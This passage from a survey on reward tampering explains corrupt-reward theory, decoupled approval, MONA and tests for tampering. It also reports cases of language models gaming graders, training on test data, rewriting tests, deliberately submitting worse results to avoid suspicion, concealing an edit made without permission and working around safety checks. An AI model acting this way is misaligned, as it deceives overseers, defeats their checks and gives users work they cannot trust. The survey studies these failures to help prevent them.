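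Better data also help only if the agent acts on them. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) puts language models in the corrupt-reward setting and gives them a single verified record of the reward channel. The models state the correct reasoning and then act greedily, a pattern already known from simpler choice problems.

If an agent can get nothing but ordinary rewards, Everitt and colleagues suggest making it optimize less hard. Their quantilizing agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If q of n states are corrupt and high rewards are common enough, a suitable threshold keeps its average regret below

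1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

With two corrupt states out of 200, this is 0.19. The agent sometimes picks a corrupt state, but it no longer seeks out the highest reward, where corruption is most likely.

The 2017 results assume that each state's corruption is fixed in advance. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can influence the corruption, for instance by building a delusion box around itself.

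### Separating the action from the question

Kumar and colleagues allow for such influence in the corrupt feedback MDP, the formal model behind REALab. It lets the agent ask for feedback. Each time step has four stages:

1. In state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ and sends a query Kₜ to whoever or whatever provides the feedback.
2. The provider gives the true feedback, Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The action moves the world to a new state, Sₜ₊₁.
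4. The agent receives the observed feedback, D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁), where c is the corruption function.

A separate reward function r(Sₜ, Aₜ) measures how well the agent does the task, and the agent never sees the function's output. The designer can freely choose the feedback function δ. A query might be a hypothetical action or a question in plain language, and the answer might be a number or a demonstration.

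In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is always the action the agent has just taken. That action helps determine Sₜ₊₁, which determines how the feedback about the action is corrupted. An action that tampers therefore distorts its own evaluation. The secure feedback assumption would rule this out by making D̃ equal to D.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) still assumes that the agent's actions can corrupt feedback, but changes what the agent asks for feedback on. The method builds on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that do whatever a supervisor would approve of, and it differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways.

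First, the supervisor gives approval instead of reward. The approval δ(s, k) is how good the supervisor thinks it would be to take action k in state s, considering all later consequences. A step towards a distant diamond earns no reward yet, but it deserves high approval. Because approval already covers the future, the agent can be myopic, meaning it maximizes only the approval for its next action.

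Second, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It takes one and asks about the other, and it learns only from the answer.

One could achieve much the same by having the agent describe each action to a supervisor and wait for a verdict before acting. The verdict on a tampering action would then arrive before the tampering, but the supervisor would have to respond before every action. Decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer later, because whether the agent asks about tampering at a given step is independent of whether it tampers at that step.

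### Why the corruption cancels

The proof concerns policy gradients, a family of learning methods that adjust a policy's parameters θ directly. After receiving the answer d̃ to a query k, the agent makes the update

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s).

The last factor is the direction θ has to move to make k more likely, and α is the step size. A high answer therefore makes k more likely, whatever action the agent took.

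Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same amount to the answer to every query. If the action leads to state s′, the observed answer is

d̃ = δ(s, k) + c(s′).

**Under this assumption, the expected update is exactly what it would be without corruption.** The proof has four steps:

1. Substitute the observed answer into the expected update. It splits into E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] and E[c(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)].
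2. The corruption c(s′) depends on the action taken, and the other factor depends on the query. These are independent, so the second term equals E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].
3. The agent draws k from π, so E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σₖ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σₖ ∇π(k | s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change, and this expression is 0.
4. Only the first term remains, and it contains no corruption.

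The second step fails for an ordinary learner because k is then the action taken, so k and c(s′) are related.

Suppose an agent can either work, which gets an approval of 1, or tamper, which gets 0 but adds 10 to whatever answer the agent receives. An ordinary learner observes 1 when it works and 0 + 10 = 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled learner tampers 20% of the time, this adds an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the answers it receives about either action. It observes an average of 1 + 2 = 3 when it asks about working and 0 + 2 = 2 when it asks about tampering, so it learns to work.

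| How often the agent tampers | Average answer about working | Average answer about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |

The difference is always 1. We can also check the update itself. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the policy, with the probability of working equal to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When the agent works 80% of the time, ∇ log π is 0.2 for working and −0.8 for tampering. The decoupled learner's expected update, before multiplying by α, is

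0.8 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16.

Without corruption, it would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 0, which is also 0.16. For the ordinary learner, it is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = −1.44, which makes tampering more likely.

The corruption cancels only on average. A single answer may be 10 too high because the agent happened to tamper while asking, so corruption still makes learning noisier. The proof doesn't require the supervisor to recognize tampering. If the supervisor thought tampering was harmless but useless, the approval of 0 would be enough.

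### If tampering changes only some of the answers

The assumption that corruption affects all feedback equally is strong. If an assistant puts its user in a good mood and she rates every suggestion two points higher, the effect cancels out. If the assistant instead gets her hooked on a game, she may give higher ratings only to suggestions to play the game. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the feedback for queries about that same action.

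In the numerical example, suppose that tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. Questions about working always get the answer 1. Questions about tampering get 0, plus 10 whenever the agent is also tampering at that step. If it tampers with probability p, their average answer is 10p, which exceeds 1 once p is greater than 10%. **The decoupled learner then prefers to tamper if it already tampers more than 10% of the time.**

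This threshold is a tipping point. An agent that tampers 5% of the time compares 1 with 0.5, so it learns to tamper less. An agent that tampers 20% of the time compares 1 with 2, so it learns to tamper more, which raises the average further. The threshold equals the difference in approval divided by the size of the inflation, so if tampering added 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.1%, and an agent might cross it just by trying random actions.

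Decoupling therefore still helps when the assumption fails, provided the agent rarely tampers to begin with. Uesato and colleagues suspect they could prove a weaker guarantee for this case but leave it to future work.

Other departures from the assumption do less damage. Suppose tampering replaces every answer with 10. If the agent tampers at 20% of steps, answers to questions about working average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, and answers to questions about tampering average 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. The agent still prefers to work, though by a smaller margin. If it tampered at every step, all the answers would be 10 and it could learn nothing.

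### A correlation through the policy

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, needs an extra correction. The action and the query are independent at any one step, but both come from the same policy, which changes during training. When the agent estimates a higher value for tampering, it tampers more often and also requests feedback on tampering more often.

To see the effect, imagine a training run that spends half its time in a phase where the agent tampers 90% of the time and half in a phase where it tampers 10% of the time. Tampering again adds 10 to every answer, so the average corruption is 9 in the first phase and 1 in the second. In each phase, the agent asks about tampering as often as it tampers:

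- **Questions about tampering** come mostly from the first phase. Their average answer is 0 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2.
- **Questions about working** come mostly from the second phase. Their average answer is 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8.

Within each phase, working gets the higher average answer, but over the whole run tampering appears much better. The correction makes each update inversely proportional to the probability of asking that question. Both phases then count equally for both questions. The average corruption is 5 for each question, so the agent compares 6 for working with 5 for tampering.

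Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval. The proof requires a separate estimate for every state and action, which isn't feasible in large environments.

The correction was tested on the problem with approvals of 1 and 0 and a corruption of 10, in 100 runs with random starting estimates. The corrected learner favoured working for more than 80% of its training steps in 98% of the runs. The uncorrected learner did so in only 15%, and an approval learner that got feedback on the action it was taking never did. The decoupled policy-gradient learner, which needs no such correction, did so in 95%. In the other 5%, its starting policy was so unfavourable that it explored too little to learn.

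Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states, four actions and corruptions larger than the rewards. They counted a learner as successful if it earned over 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied the approval. The decoupled policy-gradient learner succeeded on all 1,000 problems, while the ordinary policy-gradient learner succeeded on 35% of them.

### The REALab experiment

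In 2020, Uesato and colleagues also tested these methods with neural networks in REALab, the simulated 3D world that stores feedback in the positions of movable blocks. In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent starts in a large room with small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

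The approval came from another neural network, which had learned the task with secure rewards and neither rewarded nor penalized tampering as such. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. They ran most agents with two random seeds and evaluated each over 5,000 episodes.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
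|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent learned from rewards that the blocks couldn't affect, so its 6% rate is roughly how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has no incentive to. The decoupled policy gradient matched this rate.

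Approval agents without decoupling already achieved most of the improvement over the standard agent. They are myopic, so they have no reason to walk across the room to tamper later. They collected apples as intended until their route brought them next to a block, then picked it up and moved it to raise their feedback. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering, and the decoupled agents mostly ignored the blocks.

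With so few seeds, the difference between average returns of 13.4 and 13.7 is not meaningful, because returns varied by up to about 1 between seeds. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points, which makes the drop from 18% to 6% more convincing. The standard agent's tampering rate was less stable, varying by 20 points across three seeds. With a penalty for detected tampering, the standard agent still tampered in 84% of episodes.

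Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, Seek-Avoid, in which some objects give positive rewards and others negative ones. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, but every approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in only 1% to 3%. For this task, Uesato and colleagues had trained the approval network to avoid tampering, using both the true and the observed rewards. If a supervisor can recognize tampering that well, myopic approval may be enough by itself, and decoupling matters more when the supervisor can't.

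Uesato and colleagues also tested agents that imitate demonstrations. These earned a return of 14.0 with secure feedback, but only about a quarter to a half as much when the demonstrations passed through the blocks. REALab encoded each demonstrated action as a number, so an agent that knocked a block out of place could receive the wrong action for the rest of the episode. With approval feedback, a displaced block shifts all the scores equally, so their order doesn't change. They attribute the lower returns to how they encoded the demonstrations, not to imitation itself.

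### What the supervisor has to provide

Decoupled approval protects feedback from corruption, but the supervisor must still give accurate feedback, which requires knowing the environment well enough to judge the long-term consequences of each action. In REALab, a network that had already mastered the task provided this feedback. A person who could judge every action as reliably as that network might have less need for the agent.

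Judging an action that the agent doesn't take is harder still. A supervisor who watches a robot push a vase can see whether it falls. If the robot only asks about pushing the vase, she has to predict what would happen. The difficulty also depends on how broad the actions are. Most people could say whether a robot should go to the kitchen, but not whether it should apply slightly more current to one of its motors. Broader actions are easier to judge, but a single one is more likely to contain a complete act of tampering, so decoupling becomes more important.

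The approval should also reflect what this particular agent will do next. The REALab network scored each action as though perfect play would follow it. Walking along a cliff edge gets a high score on that basis but may be a bad idea for an agent that often stumbles. Ideally the approval would change as the agent improves, but adjusting it that way is an unnatural task for a human supervisor.

The amount of feedback needed is another obstacle. The agents in REALab trained for about 100 million steps, far more than any person could judge. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those experiments did not test for tampering.

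The theory also doesn't predict how a neural network will generalize. Even if careful checks prevent all tampering during training, the agent could learn a policy that tampers in new situations. Decoupled approval stops successful tampering from reinforcing itself, but it doesn't teach an agent to avoid tampering unless the supervisor disapproves of tampering. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with other defences, such as using a detector to decide whether an agent is safe to deploy.

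### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind developed the myopic part of this approach into a method of its own, which they tested on language models as well as in a gridworld. *MONA* takes its name from "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent in state s chooses the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + (expected sum of later rewards).

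A MONA agent chooses the one that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

The method targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. For example, an early step might disable a sensor and a later one collect the reward. If training doesn't pass the later reward back to the early step, the agent has no incentive to take that step. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the scheme, as long as the early step doesn't look especially useful.

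The gridworld, Camera Dropbox, is a simple case of sensor tampering. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode as soon as it detects a box going in. The designer wants exactly one box in the hole, but the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then put both boxes into the hole. If the honest solution takes 6 steps and the dishonest one takes 20, the honest one earns 0.94 and the dishonest one earns 1.80, so an ordinary agent blocks the camera.

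In the experiment, the approval was the expected future reward under a policy that solves the task as intended. Pushing a box towards the camera earns no immediate reward, and it gets less approval than pushing the box towards the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the experiment's published data:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
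|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on an agent that had already learned to block the camera every time. The agent unlearned the trick and adopted the intended behaviour, so the method doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the trick.

The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in tasks with two steps. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which was rewarded according to how many of those tests it passed. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The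 model trained with MONA earned less of the observed reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both results held across ten random seeds.

In the second task, the model summarized a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, having access only to its own summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, whereas the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most

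0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The MONA model reached roughly this limit. The ordinary model exceeded it without alerting the monitor, because it had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for the other. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's stayed the same. Both models received the same rewards for the same steps, and differed only in whether the reward for the decision also influenced how the model learned to write summaries.

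The monitor contributed less to this result than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information in its tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

### What myopia leaves open

MONA doesn't separate the action from the query, so it doesn't protect against tampering that increases feedback within a single step. In the earlier example, where tampering immediately adds 10 to the feedback, a myopic agent still compares 1 with 10, so it has an incentive to tamper. The approval policy gradient in REALab has the same weakness. Like MONA, it combined myopic learning with far-sighted approval, and it tampered in 18% of episodes. A MONA agent can also gain by persuading its overseer that an action is better than it is.

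The designer therefore has to make each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate. In Camera Dropbox, agents that optimized over more steps were more likely to learn to block the camera, though they were also better at the task when the approval was poor. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, agents learned to block it only when they optimized over more steps than before. A designer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest tampering plan takes has to guess conservatively how many steps the agent can safely optimize over.

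Myopia also limits what the agent can learn. The paper proves that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would expect after each action, a MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. But it can't learn strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. The paper's example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned such a move. MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was sufficient. They intended it for more capable agents whose plans people can no longer check.

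The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. It is strongest when overseers predict whether an action will help, and it disappears if they wait for the actual outcome and approve based on that, because this recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. In the loan task, the researchers tried one option in between, giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and using the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. Because the copy was fixed, it couldn't learn to cooperate with the agent, but the agent soon learned to exploit it by writing summaries whose tone led it to discriminate by nationality.

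The ideal approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The approval was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus that of hacking. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

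These were small pilot runs, mostly with a single seed and at most 3,072 training steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million. The agent could hardly push a box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make it competent, or it might teach it to block the camera.

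## Testing whether a trained agent tampers

A clean record like that of Heath's agent may only reflect incompetence. Other agents disturb their reward by accident, or act at random because they never learned the task. To tell these cases apart, a test needs four things:

1. a way to tamper that the agent can reach
2. a measure of true performance that the agent never sees
3. a control group that can't tamper but is otherwise the same
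4. a calculation of which behaviour the reward favours

A test can reveal whether an agent cheats only if the agent has an opportunity to cheat. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) tested language models as agents on a range of tasks. No agent cheated in any run on AIME 2025, a set of contest mathematics problems, so a developer who used only that test would have rated every agent honest. But an automated judge flagged most runs for cheating on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions.

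*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how to measure true performance separately from reward. A language model receives six digits and a rule that turns each digit into a pair, so the correct answer has twelve digits, all of them 1 or 2. The program that assigns the reward checks only the last two digits, while the researchers check all twelve. A random string of twelve 1s and 2s earns the reward one time in four but is fully correct only one time in 4,096. If training raises the reward but not the share of fully correct answers, the model has learned to satisfy the checker rather than do the task.

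The control group shows how often an agent appears to tamper when it has no incentive to. In REALab, for example, the baseline agent disturbed the reward blocks in 6% of episodes although it had nothing to gain.

The calculation matters because an agent can tamper for different reasons. If tampering earns the most reward, an agent that tampers has learned what its training rewarded, and the designer has to change the reward or protect it. If honest work earns more, the agent has failed to learn the highest-reward policy, and the fault may lie in the learning algorithm. The digit task fits neither case, because a fully correct answer earns the same reward as one with only the last two digits right.

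Testers also need a way to recognize tampering. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), current tests often rely on a language model that reads the agent's reasoning afterwards. Simple numerical rules can mislead too. Metoyer at first labelled an agent a "farmer" if it repeated a rewarded event more than five times per episode, but agents that had learned nothing also exceeded this threshold because their episodes were so long.

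### An agent that can reset its own needs

Metoyer's 2026 experiment comes close to the design above. The agent also earned reward for solving the task, so its true performance wasn't hidden from it, but Metoyer recorded that performance separately from the total reward the agent was maximizing.

The experiment used two small gridworlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. An agent that finishes at step t gets a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the step limit, so the reward for a quick solution is close to 1.

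The agent also has three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows at a fixed rate and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The total drive is

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step, the agent earns the old drive minus the new one, so relieving a need brings reward and letting needs grow costs reward. The designer hopes that this will lead the agent to the key and the door, and it does help. With normal settings and only the task reward, 11 of 20 training runs solved DoorKey. With slowly growing needs added, all 20 did.

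Metoyer then gave the agent an action that resets all three needs to 0. This is reward-input tampering, because it changes the numbers that the reward function takes as input but not the function itself. The agent also observes its need levels, so the action changes those observations, but it doesn't affect the agent's view of the grid.

Each run trained an agent for two million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy-gradient method. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time towards the end of training. Without the reset action, 71 of 80 runs solved DoorKey, and with it only 2 of 80 did. In KeyCorridor, 20 of 20 runs were solved without the reset action and 0 of 20 with it.

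### Why the reward favours solving the task

One might assume that resetting the needs simply paid better than looking for the goal. It doesn't, because the agent can't collect more relief than it had drive to begin with. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards from the needs add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ ≤ 0.75, with t = T.

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they all cancel (a telescoping sum). Suppose the agent resets its needs at the start, for a reward of 0.75. If each of the three needs then grows by 1/40 per step for ten steps, each reaches 0.25 and the drive rises to 3 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The agent loses 0.1875 in reward over those steps, and a second reset only regains that amount, so the total is still 0.75.

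The limit still holds with discounting. If each step of delay multiplies rewards by γ, the sum subtracts each intermediate drive one step before adding it back. The subtraction therefore has at least as much weight as the addition, so discounting can't raise the total.

If the agent doesn't solve the task, it earns nothing else, so its total for the episode is at most 0.75. The shortest solution in DoorKey typically takes 17 steps and earns a task reward of about 0.98 before discounting, plus some relief. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each grid by replaying solutions in which the agent resets its needs at the start, and sometimes again just before the goal. On the worst layout, the best of these solutions earned 1.46 after discounting, almost twice the maximum for an unsolved episode.

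**The best policy therefore tampers once or twice and then finishes the task.** Metoyer calculated this policy exactly for a simplified grid. When needs grow slowly, it resets them once at the start and reaches the goal in 12 steps. When they grow faster, it resets them twice and takes 13 steps. Resetting is worth only 0.012 more than never resetting in the first case and 0.048 more in the second, partly because the key and the door relieve needs anyway.

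The trained agents earned a discounted total of about 0.7 in DoorKey, less than half of what was available. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about 15% of episodes. Their choices among the seven actions stayed close to random, so it would be misleading to say that they had learned to press a pleasure button. An agent that acts at random uses the reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents used it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster.

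Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. An agent that acts almost at random resets its needs so often that it already collects most of the 0.75. It gets a reward immediately after each reset but rarely reaches the goal, so learning mostly adjusts when it resets. The agent reached the goal by chance early in nearly every run, but it learned to reach it reliably in only a few.

### Charging for the reset

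Metoyer also tested what happens if each reset costs the agent some reward. These results are for DoorKey with slowly growing needs:

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task | Steps spent on resets (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In the simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for using it exceeds 0.0114, so the improvement came at roughly the penalty where tampering stopped increasing total reward. Before running the experiment, Metoyer predicted that the agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1 and that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task. At that penalty, agents with the reset action still learned more slowly than agents without it.

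A designer can penalize an action only after identifying it as tampering, and could then often just remove the action instead. Penalizing tampering also doesn't always work, since REALab's standard agent kept tampering despite a penalty for detected tampering.

The experiment covers two small worlds and one learning algorithm, and the reset is always within reach. Metoyer finished the experiments before working out the argument that solving yields more reward. The check of the 200 layouts assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch. Metoyer didn't vary how strongly training encourages random exploration, which could matter a lot for agents that ended up acting almost at random.

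Even so, the result exposes a gap in the incentive analysis, which describes only what an optimal agent would do. A causal diagram of DoorKey correctly shows that an agent may have a reason to use the reset, because there is a path from the reset to the reward. An optimal agent's behavior is harmless here, but a real learner can do much worse than the optimum, so a proof that tampering isn't optimal is not enough to show that an agent will do its task.

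### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting studied a case in which tampering is the best policy. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that three conditions hold:

- One action always brings the maximum observed reward of 1.
- No honest action brings more than some r below 1, on average.
- The tampering action is available in every state.

Suppose later rewards are discounted by a factor γ. An agent that tampers at every step gets 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy can get. If it acts honestly once and then always tampers, it gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so tampering is strictly better at every step. For example, with r = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 9.8.

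A language model that grades its own answers meets these conditions if its grade is its reward. It can give itself a 1 for any answer, while an honest grader with imperfect answers averages less. Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries by how closely the wording matched a reference summary. Each training run had 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

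| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | the true score |
| Honest | yes | the true score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

Llama's rewards for summaries in the Selfgrade condition soon rose close to 1, while its true score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence that occurred without any reward for it. Only the difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is evidence of tampering. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for both the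 reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear.

The proof shows why a model would give itself high grades, but not why its answers would be worse than in the control condition. In the Selfgrade condition, a good answer and nonsense earn the same reward, so training favors neither. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But a correct answer earned no extra reward, so Mistral may just have kept an ability it already had.

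The case is hard to classify. If the model's grading is part of the implemented reward function, an inflated grade is reward-function tampering. If a separate program reads the grade and passes it on as the reward, an inflated grade is a false input. Either way, the designer relies on the model to grade honestly, and the reward gives it no incentive to.

### Models that change the grader

In the Selfgrade condition, the designer gives the model control of its reward. Other studies look at whether models take control themselves. In the best-known early study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments with loopholes. The models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function, though in far fewer than 1% of trials.

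*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used a deliberately insecure environment to study tampering during training. A language model wrote programs and could also edit the code that tested them. It learned to replace the tests with ones that always pass, which is a clear case of reward-function tampering. The paper doesn't present this setup as typical, and points out that restricting the model's access would be simpler than the remedy it studies.

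*OWE-Bench* (2026) gave fourteen models long engineering tasks and kept the real grader out of their reach. Language models read all 2,912 runs for signs of cheating, and people then checked each reported case and confirmed 38, or 1.3% of runs. One model edited the program that collects its changes, to hide some of them. None of the attempts to alter the grader raised a score, because the final check used its own clean copy of the code. Eight other attempts to cheat earned some credit before the researchers set those scores to zero. The highest cheating rate, 5.3%, belonged to a model in the middle of the ranking, so cheating wasn't limited to weak models.

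A clean copy blocks the causal path from the agent's edits to its score, so these attempts could not change the reward. They still show that some models will try to tamper, and a test based only on scores would have missed the attempts.

### Models that change what the grader measures

Most recent reports describe models that leave the grader alone and exploit what it measures. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task where the model had to make some training code run faster. The model moved the work to a part of the program that the timer didn't cover. The timer still worked, but its reading no longer reflected how long the work took. If we count the timer's position as part of the sensor, this is reward-input tampering, much like holding a photograph in front of a camera. If we count it as part of the reward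 function, we could instead say the model gamed a bad formula for speed that the designer chose.

In another task from the same notes, the model had to build a forecasting program, and it trained the program on the grader's test data. The model did not change the grader or its data, which suggests gaming. But the designer expected a high test score to indicate accurate forecasts of unseen data, and training on the test data broke that relation, so the case also fits the definition of input tampering.

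Other models do the same thing less directly. *Open-Endedness Bench* recorded 36 instances of cheating by six models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 of them, and in 22 of those the agent looked at which test items it had failed and wrote training examples to cover them. The GPT models cheated much less often, usually by repeating the same training procedure with different random seeds and keeping the best result. This is closer to gaming, because every score was a real measurement and the agent only chose the luckiest one.

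*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted known kinds of shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks, so its designers knew in advance what cheating would look like. They judged that 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents involved reward hacking. Prompts that stressed the need for valid results reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid. These cases are mostly gaming. This 57.1% and the 1.3% in *OWE-Bench* can both be right, because *BAITBENCH* planted easy shortcuts while *OWE-Bench* tried to close them.

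Cheating is also easy to detect when a task can't be done honestly. On impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% of the time with a prompt against cheating, according to *Section 4a* of the same notes. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time without that prompt and 37.5% with it. These rates don't show how often a model would cheat on problems it could solve honestly, because here an honest attempt always fails.

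Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The model sometimes extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time people need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

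### Models that hide what they did

Some models have also concealed rule-breaking. In one case in *Section 4b* of the notes, Claude Mythos Preview had used data it shouldn't have seen and could have submitted a nearly perfect result. It deliberately gave up observed reward by submitting a worse one to look less suspicious. A test that looks only for implausibly high scores could miss such cases.

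Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that early versions of the same model made an edit without permission and then covered it up. Anthropic called such concealment extremely rare and is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 also worked around safety checks to finish users' tasks, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored.

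Hiding evidence counts as reward tampering if an overseer uses that evidence to rate the work and the rating becomes the reward, because the reward process then receives a false input. If nobody uses the evidence to set a reward, hiding it undermines oversight but doesn't affect the reward process. Neither case is observation tampering, because the model is changing what others see. None of the language-model cases above is a clear example of a model falsifying its own observations, as an agent with a delusion box would.

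Behaviour that doesn't tamper with the reward may still result from it. If an environment rewards a model for finishing tasks by any available means, the model may learn to do the same elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reward hacking during training becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

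### Do trained policies pursue reward at all?

The theory in the earlier sections assumes that an agent maximizes reward. Some alignment researchers object that very few trained systems do. They argue that reward changes a policy during training but doesn't have to become the policy's goal.

Suppose a robot learns by a policy-gradient method and gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward reinforces the behaviour that led to it, such as recognizing rubbish and walking to the bin. The robot has never pressed the button that delivers its reward, so training has never reinforced pressing it. If the robot later understands what the button does, it may even avoid pressing it, because doing so would train it to care about the button instead of the rubbish.

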